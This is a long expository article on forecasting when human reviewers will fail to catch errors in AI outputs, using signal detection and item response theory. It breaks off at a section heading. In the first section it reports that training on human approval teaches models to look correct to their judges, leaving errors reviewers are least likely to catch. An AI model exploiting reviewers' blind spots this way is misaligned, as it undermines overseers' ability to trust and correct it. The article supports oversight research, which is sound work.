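# Forecasting where human reviewers will fail to verify AI outputs

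## What it means to forecast a reviewer's failure

People still decide whether much of what AI systems produce is good enough to use. A programmer reads code written by a model and either merges it or sends it back. A paid rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. These reviewers make mistakes. Forecasting verification failure means estimating, before a review, how likely a particular reviewer is to reach the wrong verdict on a particular output. With a good enough estimate, an organisation could send that output to someone better able to judge it, or choose not to rely on the verdict.

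A reviewer's mistake can affect more than the output under review. Developers train models on human judgments, so when raters repeat a mistake, the model learns it. Automated testing also depends on human judgments. Many evaluators now use one language model to grade another, but they first check the grader against "gold labels", which combine several people's ratings of each output (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025). People also give final approval where automatic checks fall short. In *VeriMath* (2026), a study of AI-written mathematics exam questions, an automatic verifier accepted 94% of the questions, while expert reviewers passed only about 56%. The researchers recommend using the system to draft questions that people must then approve, but this safeguard helps only as far as those people can see what is wrong.

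The Alignment Project, an international research fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists systematic human error among the problems it wants researchers to work on. *Cognitive Science*, part of the fund's research agenda, considers a model that produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at once. Human raters judge these outputs, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers use the judgments to train the model. The model has more information about the task than the raters or their AI helpers do. AISI gives the example of a model writing code for raters who cannot tell whether or how it will run just by reading it.

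Both conditions matter. If quality were a matter of taste, raters could disagree but none of them would be wrong. If they knew as much as the model, they could redo the task and compare the results. AISI traces raters' errors to causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning, which push many people in the same direction. These errors are harder to remove than random ones, because averaging over more raters leaves them in place, but they are also the only kind that anyone could hope to forecast.

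The problem is likely to grow. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that as AI systems overtake people in more domains, those giving feedback can no longer evaluate whether outputs are correct, helpful or safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Training on human approval teaches a model to look correct to its judges, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, a forecast fitted to an older model's mistakes will overestimate how well reviewers catch a newer model's mistakes.

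### Two ways to be wrong

An item here is one AI output and the task it answers, as the reviewer sees them. The reviewer accepts or rejects the output, and fails if that verdict disagrees with the answer key, a trusted record of which outputs are right. The key must come from a source more reliable than the reviewers under study. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot, so that the specialist's judgments can serve as the key for scoring everyone else.

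Even careful human answer keys contain mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people graded AI agents that operate a computer, then read an AI verifier's reasoning about the same runs. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. One grader had missed that the agent never gave the user the list it had found. The graders may have made some of the changes out of deference to the verifier, but in their comments they describe going back to the screenshots and finding the fault there.

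A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output (a missed error) or by rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Assessing a reviewer requires both rates because overall accuracy, the measure people usually use, can hide how often each kind of failure occurs.

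Overall accuracy can hide how many errors reviewers miss. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of the wrong ones and reject 45 of the 900 right ones, a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. They judge 915 outputs correctly, for an accuracy of 91.5%, but accept 40 wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would catch no errors and still score 90%, only 1.5 percentage points lower.

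Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a better description. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI-assisted work. They measure discernment as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the catch rate, F the false-rejection rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewers in the example have a d′ of about 1.9, and someone tossing a coin has a d′ of zero. The other half of the description is a threshold: how much likelier the evidence must be under "wrong" than under "right" before the reviewer rejects. If correct verdicts earn no reward of their own, the best threshold is

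β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right output, β* is 9. If missing an error is nine times as bad, β* falls to 1. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 outputs when reviewers keep a d′ of 1.9 and change only their threshold. The calculations use the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

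| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Overall accuracy | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 100 |
| Reviewers in the example | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 40 |
| Same d′, threshold 9 | 42 | 16 | 92.6% | 58 |
| Same d′, threshold 1 | 83 | 154 | 82.9% | 17 |

The most accurate reviewers in the table let through 18 more errors than those in the example, while the reviewers who let through the fewest errors are less accurate than a person who never checks. So a manager who rewards accuracy when errors are rare encourages reviewers to check less carefully. Rewarding only the catch rate has the opposite problem, because a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as Peh and colleagues put it. Their remedy is to place true but surprising statements beside the errors and score both.

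The rates of misses and false rejections can also move in opposite directions across different kinds of material. When lay people tried to tell real legal images from synthetic ones in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), the categories with more false rejections tended to have fewer misses. A forecast of "72% accurate on this sort of output" therefore omits which kind of error to expect. The distinction matters for experts too. Education experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10% of its correct assessments.

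### Three forecasts that people confuse

Three probabilities are easily confused: the chance that the AI is wrong, the chance that this reviewer would notice, and the chance that an expert would do better. A model's own uncertainty is at best evidence about the first. The next three example outputs are also invented, and they leave out false rejections for simplicity.

| Output | Chance the AI is wrong | Reviewer's catch rate | Expert's catch rate | Chance an error passes the reviewer | Chance an error passes the expert |
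|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 99% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 90% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The three forecasts single out different outputs. The AI is most likely to be wrong on A, but the ordinary reviewer would almost certainly spot the mistake there. B is the output most likely to carry an error past the reviewer. An hour of an expert's time helps most on C, where it gains five percentage points, compared with half a point on B.

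Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued for estimating machine error and human error separately for each instance. They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors and a neural network each examined for a disease caused by diabetes. The network's average error rate was about 4%, compared with 5.5% for the doctors, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images. Dividing the images between the network and the doctors, and using the doctors' freed time on the ones they kept, lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Sorting the images by the network's uncertainty alone gave some improvement, but predicting both kinds of error and sorting by the difference gave more.

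Raghu and colleagues also write human error as a function of effort, meaning the time a doctor spends or the number of doctors who look. This applies to reviewing too, since a forecast made for a reviewer who spends two minutes on an output doesn't hold for one who spends an afternoon. Their result applies less directly, because the doctors diagnosed the photographs themselves rather than judging a diagnosis the network had already made.

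Answering a question and judging someone else's answer are different skills, and a person can be good at one without being good at the other. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two language models that each got 803 right answers on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions when working alone. Both reviewed a third model's draft answers, 786 of which were right. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, lowering the total to 762. The other corrected 93 errors and changed 66 right answers to wrong ones, raising the total to 813. Human reviewers may not differ as much, but any reviewer whose answers replace the originals must correct more errors than they introduce to improve the total.

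### Borrowing from the examiners

Exam writers have long faced a similar problem, because they have to estimate how hard each question is before any pupil has answered it. England's exam boards try to keep papers equally demanding from year to year, but nobody can determine how hard students will find a paper until they take it, according to the government's guidance, *GCSE and A level grading*. The boards therefore set the marks needed for each grade afterwards. Benton (2020) writes in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* that estimating the relative difficulty of two tests in advance has "long been a holy grail in test development". He found that when experts compared mathematics questions and ranked them by difficulty, their judgments predicted the real difficulty about as well as a single pupil's answers would have. Trials with pupils work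 far better, and the agency that develops England's primary school tests tries every question on around a thousand of them. But trials burden schools and risk leaking the questions. Collecting the data can also take months and several thousand test-takers, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). Researchers therefore keep trying to predict difficulty from the question itself.

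In this analogy, the reviewer is the pupil, the AI output is the question, and the reviewer's verdict is the response, which is marked against an answer key. Just as a hard question is one that many pupils get wrong, an output with high checking difficulty is one that many reviewers misjudge, however easy or hard the original task was to solve. Knowing the difficulty in advance is more pressing than in schools, because an exam board can wait for the results and move its grade boundaries, but a missed error may already have affected a model's training or reached customers by the time anyone counts it.

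Peh and colleagues have done the closest existing work to this analogy, applying the full range of test theory to people working with AI. However, they aim to certify how skilled a person is rather than predict which outputs that person will fail to verify. Their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, and they work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. Published research appears to supply the parts of a forecasting system, but no one seems to have assembled them and tested the whole system yet.

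A forecast starts from past verdicts, scored against an answer key, and a statistical model that separates the reviewer's skill from the output's difficulty. Examiners use item response theory for this. A new output has no past verdicts, so the forecaster must predict its difficulty from features visible before review, which requires some knowledge of what makes an AI's error hard to catch. A single skill score would also fail to distinguish a reviewer who reads code well and statistics badly from one who does the reverse, so it helps to diagnose which checking skills each reviewer lacks. A routing rule then uses these estimates to decide which outputs go to the scarce experts. Examiners can assume that some people are able to answer the questions and that somebody has the correct answers. Both assumptions are in doubt on a superhuman task, where the AI outperforms every available reviewer,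 so the forecaster has to find a substitute for the answer key or manage without one.

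## Separating the reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the output

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on which errors they see. A reviewer who catches 50% of the wrong outputs they see may be better than one who catches 73%, if the first had much subtler errors to find. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) shows that simple averages give misleading rankings of AI systems when questions differ widely in difficulty and not every system answers every question. Human review meets both conditions, because outputs vary in difficulty and no reviewer reads them all.

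Item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to separate skill from difficulty, estimates both together from all the reviewers' verdicts. An output that even strong reviewers misjudge gets a high difficulty estimate, and a reviewer who judges such outputs correctly gets a higher skill estimate. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that difficulties stay comparable even if not everyone answered every item, because the estimates account for the ability of those who did.

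### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest IRT model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one number for each person and one for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the reviewer's ability and b is the output's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and the probability of a correct verdict depends only on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the reviewer is right half the time, and each further point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, and analysts usually set it at the average reviewer's ability or the average output's difficulty.

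For a wrong output the correct verdict is to reject, so the formula gives a catch rate. In an invented case, two reviewers face two errors:

| Reviewer | Easy error (b = −0.5) | Hard error (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 73% | 18% |
| θ = 2 | 92% | 50% |

The two colleagues above could be these two reviewers. If the weaker reviewer sees only errors like the easy one and the stronger reviewer sees only errors like the hard one, their raw catch rates are 73% and 50%, so the weaker reviewer appears more skilled.

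The Rasch model assumes that extra ability helps equally on every item. The two-parameter model, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) credits to Birnbaum (1968), drops that assumption:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new number, a, is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct verdict rises with ability. Suppose the hard error has a = 2, perhaps because anyone who knows a certain theorem will see it and hardly anyone else will. The weaker reviewer now catches it 5% of the time and the stronger one still 50%, so using the stronger reviewer raises the chance of catching it by 45 percentage points. With a = 0.5, the figures are 32% and 50%, a gain of only 18 points. Two equally difficult errors can therefore differ in how much a stronger reviewer improves the chance of catching them. Discrimination also helps check the answer key,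 because the key may be wrong if strong reviewers do worse than weak ones on some output.

The analyst must estimate the extra parameter for every output, so Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) kept to a Rasch-type model in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. Their study comes close to measuring how hard outputs are to check. The test-takers were 17 open-weight language models, and the items were pupils' short answers to science questions. Each model gave each answer one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and was right if its label matched the experts'. On one of the two data sets, Gemma-3-12B labelled 16.6% of the hardest fifth of answers correctly, against 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some decline on hard answers is inevitable, since the researchers derived the difficulties from the same labelling results. But how steeply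 a model declined on one data set correlated at 0.84 with how steeply it declined on the other.

Examiners often add a third parameter, a floor for guessing, because a pupil who guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. Reviewers have no such fixed floor, because a reviewer who can't judge the outputs will catch every error if they reject when in doubt and none if they accept.

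### Why a verdict is not an exam answer

A reviewer who rejects 95% of all outputs, good or bad, will catch 95% of the errors, because the right verdict on a wrong output is always "reject". A Rasch model fitted to wrong outputs alone would give this reviewer an ability of 2.9 if the errors are of average difficulty, well above the stronger reviewer in the table. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because the right letter changes from one question to the next, so a pupil who always answers "B" gains little.

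Such habits also distort estimates of difficulty. Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory*, describe the problem for people who decide whether two photographs show the same person. Cautious observers who say "different" when in doubt make pairs of different people look easier than they are. Signal detection measures cannot correct this for a single pair, because they need both hits and false alarms, and one pair can produce only one of these, depending on whether it shows the same person. The same limitation applies to a single AI output, because reviewers can catch an error only in a wrong output and can falsely reject only a correct one. Comparisons between groups are also distorted, because forensic examiners avoid the confident ends of a rating scale. Many pairs have therefore appeared harder for examiners than for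 students, although the examiners are more able.

Jeckeln and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 197 students 225 sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and asking for the odd one out. The students made no "same or different" decision, so a general reluctance to say "different" couldn't affect the result. Someone testing reviewers could likewise show them a right and a wrong version of an output side by side and ask which is wrong, to measure how well they tell the two apart. In ordinary work, though, reviewers see a single output and must decide whether it is good enough, so a forecast must also account for how readily they reject.

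One way to get both is to fit the Rasch model twice, once to the wrong outputs and once to the right ones. Each reviewer then has two abilities: w for rejecting wrong outputs and r for accepting right ones. Each output has a difficulty relative to others of its own kind. The two abilities combine into

sensitivity = w + r

threshold = (r − w) / 2

The reviewer who rejects 95% of everything has w = 2.9 and r = −2.9. Their sensitivity is zero, and their threshold of −2.9 means they reject on almost no evidence. A reviewer who catches 60% of average errors and rejects 5% of average correct outputs has w = 0.4 and r = 2.9, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.3 and a threshold of about 1.3.

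Apart from the units, these are the two quantities of signal detection theory. Rasch's formula uses a logistic curve where signal detection theory uses the bell curve, which has a similar shape. In bell-curve units, sensitivity is d′ and the threshold is

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

with H the catch rate and F the false-rejection rate, as before. The reviewers with rates of 60% and 5%, whose d′ is 1.9, have a c of 0.7. A positive c means that they are slow to reject. The best threshold β* in the previous section was a likelihood ratio, and c converts to that form as exp(c × d′), here about 3.7.

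Putting the difficulty b of the individual output back in gives a model that can forecast either kind of failure:

P(reject a wrong output) = Φ(d′/2 − c − b)

P(reject a right output) = Φ(−d′/2 − c + b)

The average b is zero for wrong outputs and right outputs separately. A high b marks an output that misleads people by looking right when it is wrong, or the reverse. The table shows reviewers with a d′ of 1.9 before and after a manager persuades them to be stricter.

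| Threshold | Average error caught | Misleading error caught (b = 1) | Average right output rejected | Misleading right output rejected (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.7 | 60% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| c = 0 | 83% | 48% | 17% | 52% |

The outputs and the reviewers' ability to detect errors are the same in every row, but an analyst who used a single ability score would conclude that the reviewers had become better at judging wrong outputs and worse at judging right ones.

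Fitting this model needs no special software. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017), a tutorial for psychologists, shows that signal detection is a form of regression. The analyst predicts whether the reviewer rejects or accepts an output from whether the output is wrong. The slope is d′, and the intercept fixes the threshold. A multilevel version estimates all the reviewers and items at once and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It also works for a reviewer who never made a false rejection, where the usual formula would give an infinite d′. When calculating by hand, Peh and colleagues add half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so a reviewer who catches ten out of ten gets a rate of 95% instead of 100%.

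A reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output can shift a lot while its sensitivity stays about the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation came in a correct version and a version that broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers also varied the attached account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. With a detailed walkthrough instead of no account, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught at least 99% of the errors, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. Their sensitivity (d′) went from 2.4 to 2.7, while their threshold (c) dropped from −0.9 to −1.6.

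In those conditions the models could not tell which restaurant each piece of evidence described. Across the whole experiment, adding that label cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. So the way an output is presented can change a verdict as much as its content does. Chen and colleagues tested no people, and because their models missed almost no errors, the estimates of d′ rest on very few misses. It is not yet known whether a detailed account would make human reviewers more suspicious or more trusting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual studies of people working with AI would miss such a shift, because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI but not the evidence threshold.

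### Severe raters and cautious raters

People who label AI outputs often score them, say from 1 to 7, instead of accepting or rejecting them. Exam boards have the same kind of data from essay markers, and psychometricians have developed rater models for it. The many-facet Rasch model is the best known:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

In this formula, θ is the quality of the output, not a person's ability. δ is how demanding the criterion is, where the criterion might be accuracy or coherence. ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is that rater's reluctance to go from score k − 1 to score k. If an output has an even chance of getting a 6 rather than a 5 from a rater of average severity, it has a 27% chance with a rater whose ρ is one unit higher. Raters also commonly prefer the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality, which affects the spacing of the τ values.

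Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected for research on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers, on four criteria. Agreement between raters was only 0.50 for factual accuracy and 0.31 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they gave so many summaries the top score. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

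Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the models. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI systems and OpenAI's best model trained on human feedback ranked third. The OpenAI model rose to second under an IRT model with no rater terms. Adding terms for severity and centrality moved it and another model trained on human feedback above every other source, including the human writers. The OpenAI model's raters had been severe, and they included the one who avoided the ends of the scale.

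Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and there are good reasons for caution. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers could not estimate a statistical model that included all 19 sources, so they fitted it to each source separately, and it isn't clear how far scores from separate fits share a scale. There is also no answer key to show that the new ranking is more accurate than the old one. The study does establish that the choice of raters can affect which AI model appears best.

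A forecaster also needs to measure a rater's skill, because severity is only a threshold. If the only scores are "accept" and "reject", a severe rater rejects more of everything. A rater who can't tell good outputs from bad ones may be neither severe nor lenient, and the many-facet model has no parameter for that weakness. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a graded response model, which adds a discrimination parameter. They fit it to language models that grade other models' work, with a separate discrimination parameter for each wording of the grading instructions. An analyst could estimate one for each human rater.

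Shared mistakes are also a problem because a rater model measures each person against the rest of the panel. If every rater overlooks the same flaw, the flawed output gets a high quality score. Without an answer key, an analyst can estimate skill only by making assumptions about how raters' errors are related. If a key is available, the analyst can use the signal detection model above and measure errors directly.

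### Collecting the verdicts

The simplest way to get an answer key for calibrating a forecast is to plant the errors. Peh and colleagues tried five times to make a model state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, but it refused every time, and such refusals sometimes came with an explanation that revealed the attempt. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. These errors imitate two common faults in machine-written summaries, omissions and claims that the source does not support. The paired versions that Chen and colleagues used are a useful addition, since a right and a wrong answer to the same task differ only in the flaw, though no reviewer should see both.

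Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. When Peh and colleagues gave the model a draft containing errors, along with the source, it corrected all of them in all 15 runs. The errors that remain in a capable model's finished work are presumably ones it did not notice, and training on human approval may also have filtered out many that people would notice. A calibration set should therefore include some natural errors that specialists found later. Because a model can catch planted errors so reliably, the calibration of a reviewer who uses an AI system will measure that system's skill instead of the reviewer's, unless the reviewer will have the same help at work.

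The share of wrong outputs in the calibration set also matters. Planting errors in half of the set is efficient, but it lowers the best threshold, β*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 1 for that set and 9 for work where a tenth of the outputs are wrong. In the previous section's table, reviewers with those thresholds caught 83% and 42% of the errors, respectively. An organisation that used the raw catch rate from the half-wrong set to forecast everyday work could therefore overestimate the everyday catch rate by a factor of two. Sensitivity should carry over between settings, but the threshold will not, so the organisation should estimate c from a batch with a realistic share of errors.

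Assignments must also overlap. Suppose one team reviews 100 outputs and catches 70% of the errors, while another team reviews a different 100 and catches 50%. The gap could come from the teams' skill or the outputs' difficulty, and no statistical model can separate the two. If both teams also review the same 40 outputs, 20 of them wrong, the analyst can compare the teams directly. If both catch 12 of those 20 errors, the likelier explanation for the gap is that the first team's original 100 outputs were easier. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, with no group of raters working only on outputs that nobody outside the group rates.

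A reviewer's results on several errors in the same document are not independent, because the reviewer may miss them all by misunderstanding the document or catch them all by happening to know the subject. Cong and colleagues faced this problem with pupils' answers to the same question, and added a term to their model for how well each grader did on each question. Without such a term, the estimates look more precise than they are.

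Even with a good design, estimating an output's difficulty precisely takes many verdicts. In the Rasch model, a verdict is most informative when the reviewer has an even chance of being right. With n verdicts on an output, the standard error of its difficulty is therefore at least 2/√n, even if the analyst knows every reviewer's ability exactly. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the forecast for a reviewer with ability θ = 0.5 and an error whose true difficulty is 2, where the correct forecast is an 18% chance of catching the error.

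| Verdicts on the output | Smallest standard error of b | Forecast if b is one standard error too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 8% to 35% |
| 17 | 0.49 | 12% to 27% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 15% to 22% |

The results of Cong and colleagues fit this calculation. They simulated new labels from their fitted model and checked whether they could recover the values used to simulate them. Their estimates of the graders' ability correlated with the true values at 0.998 or better. Their estimates of the answers' difficulty correlated at 0.90, with a typical error of 0.5, about what the table gives for 17 verdicts. The ability estimates were better because each drew on a grader's labels for every answer, while each difficulty estimate drew on only 17 labels.

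Their test on real data is more demanding, because the simulation assumes that the model is correct. They split the 17 graders at random into two groups and estimated the difficulties separately from each, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79. By the standard formula for changing the length of a test, estimates from two panels of five such graders would correlate at about 0.69, and those from two panels of three at about 0.57. Three to five raters may be enough to identify the severe ones, but they give only a rough idea of how hard an individual output is to judge. Human panels could do better or worse than these language models.

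A moderate correlation between reviewers also doesn't prove that they have different strengths. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewing systems on errors planted in real astrophysics papers. Systems with similar catch rates often caught different errors, and the correlations between their detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Chance could account for much of this. If the errors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the Rasch model predicts a correlation of about 0.29 between two average reviewers who differ only in luck. Before profiling each reviewer's separate skills, an analyst should check that the reviewers disagree more than a single scale predicts.

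### A few reviewers and many outputs

IRT was developed for exams, in which thousands of pupils answer a few dozen questions. In AI benchmarks, a small number of models usually answer a very large number of questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when researchers apply the standard IRT tools to benchmarks.

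Jiang and colleagues took realistic abilities and item characteristics from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three IRT models. Because they had set the true values, they could measure how well four estimation methods recovered them across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The classical methods were sometimes too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but their rankings and estimates for individual items could be unreliable when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

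The warning about individual items applies fully to human review, where perhaps 20 people judge several hundred outputs. It is the most serious warning for a forecaster, who needs to know which outputs people will misjudge. A wrong ranking of reviewers does less harm if the predicted chances of failure are still about right. The warning about clusters probably applies too, because a pool that combines crowd workers with a few specialists is likely to have two groups of abilities with few people in between. Computing time should rarely rule out the slower classical methods, since even 40 reviewers judging 300 outputs each would produce only 12,000 verdicts.

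Human reviewers have time to check only a fraction of the outputs, so their data have gaps, whereas a language model can answer every question in a benchmark. Reviewers also tire, learn and change their standards. In the summarisation data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's severity varied from one source of summaries to another, although some of those estimates were based on few ratings.

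When an output has few verdicts, analysts can make forecasts less erratic by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are rare. If three average reviewers all miss an error, the Rasch model on its own estimates the error's difficulty as infinite and predicts that nobody will ever catch it. If the analyst instead assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 0.9, and an average reviewer has a 29% chance of catching the error. Cong and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both use assumptions of this kind. However, these assumptions also pull the estimated difficulty of every output with few verdicts towards the average, including the unusually deceptive outputs that matter most.

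Before paying any reviewers, an organisation can use simulation to test whether its plan is good enough. It can simulate verdicts with the planned numbers of reviewers, outputs and overlaps, include a cluster of specialists if it expects one, and check how closely the estimates match the values it put in. But even a well-measured calibration set provides difficulty estimates only for outputs that people have already judged, and a forecast has to cover new ones.

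## Predicting difficulty before anyone has reviewed the output

A forecaster can estimate how hard a new output will be to verify by comparing its subject, method and style with those of outputs that reviewers have already judged. If reviewers often missed errors in proofs that used an unfamiliar method, a new proof that uses an unfamiliar method will probably be hard to check too. The forecaster needs to know how much difficulty each feature adds.

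The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published a model for this in 1973. His linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch formula, in which the chance of a correct verdict depends on the gap between the reviewer's ability θ and the output's difficulty b. But instead of estimating a separate b for every item, it calculates b as a weighted sum of the item's features:

b = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the item has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the difficulty the feature adds, and w₀ is the difficulty of an item with none of the features. Fischer's features were mental steps. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) credits the model with the idea that several "cognitive operations" may combine to determine how hard an item is.

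In this hypothetical example, a wrong output has three features that make its error harder to catch. The last column shows how often a reviewer with θ = 0.5 would catch the error as each feature is added.

| Feature | Added difficulty | Difficulty so far | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 82% |
| Unfamiliar method | +1.2 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Error far from its visible effect | +0.8 | 1.0 | 38% |
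| Fluent justification | +0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

The analyst estimates the weights from past verdicts. For 300 outputs, the ordinary Rasch model must estimate 300 difficulties, while this model estimates four weights, so it can work with few verdicts per output. But it makes the strong assumption that two outputs with the same features are equally hard. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the development from Fischer's work to the more general explanatory item response models of De Boeck and Wilson (2004), which can include an error term for whatever the features leave out. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.9, the true difficulty in the example could easily be 0.6 or 2.4, and the catch rate 48% or 13%.

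If features determine a question's difficulty, a test writer can also choose features to produce the difficulty they want. The American psychologist Susan Embretson did this in the 1990s with abstract puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a grid. More rules, and more abstract ones, make a puzzle harder, so she could generate puzzles from a specification and predict their difficulty. Someone planting errors in a calibration set could do the same to make sure that some are very hard to find.

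Someone forecasting a reviewer's mistakes, unlike an exam writer, does not know the right answer. In the invented case, anyone can see that the method is unfamiliar, but only a person who has found the error knows how far it is from its effect. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) gives a real example, in which volunteers identified the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. It proposes replacing each photograph's difficulty with one term for the camera's site and another for the species. The site is known in advance, but the species is what the volunteers have to identify. A forecaster without the answer can either use only the visible features or calculate a catch rate for each kind of error the output might contain and weight it by how common that error is.

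### Predicting difficulty from the text

Fischer's method depends on experts who devise the features and code every item by hand. Language models can now do the coding. Razavi and Powers (2026) had one rate 5,170 primary-school questions on features that expert focus groups had helped to define, 20 for mathematics and 13 for reading. Predictions from those ratings correlated with the real difficulty at up to 0.87, according to Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*

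Regression on embeddings can predict a question's difficulty without anyone naming the features that make it hard. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. The analyst estimates the difficulty of old questions from people's or models' answers, fits a regression that predicts those difficulties from the questions' embeddings, and applies it to the embedding of a new question.

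Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested difficulty prediction on 217,268 questions from 22 data sets, using answers from 172 language models. On held-out data, the predicted difficulties accounted for the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agent Psychometrics*. They predicted which programming tasks AI agents would complete, using embeddings and a language model's ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The baseline forecast uses only the agent's average success rate. The last column comes from an item response theory (IRT) model fitted to all the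 results, including the ones being predicted.

| Forecast for | Baseline | Best forecast from features | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in a familiar benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| A benchmark absent from the training data | 0.57–0.64 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.91 |

Accuracy fell when the tasks came from an unfamiliar source, as they would for an organisation whose AI starts doing a new kind of work. Some of the accuracy also came from adding the reference solution to the embedding, which raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark, but a forecaster who had a reference solution for every AI output would have little need for reviewers.

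Human difficulty has been much harder to predict in this way. Xiong and colleagues review earlier attempts on the US medical licensing exam. One study combined embeddings with linguistic and other features for 12,038 questions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the real difficulty. In a 2024 competition on the same exam, the best entry reached 0.27. Its typical error was 0.299, while predicting the average difficulty for every question would have given 0.311. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question is hard for a language model when the model's training text contained little like it. An embedding might well pick that up but is less informative about what a medical student forgot or misread, which may explain why difficulty is easier to predict for models than for people.

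### Asking a language model what people will find hard

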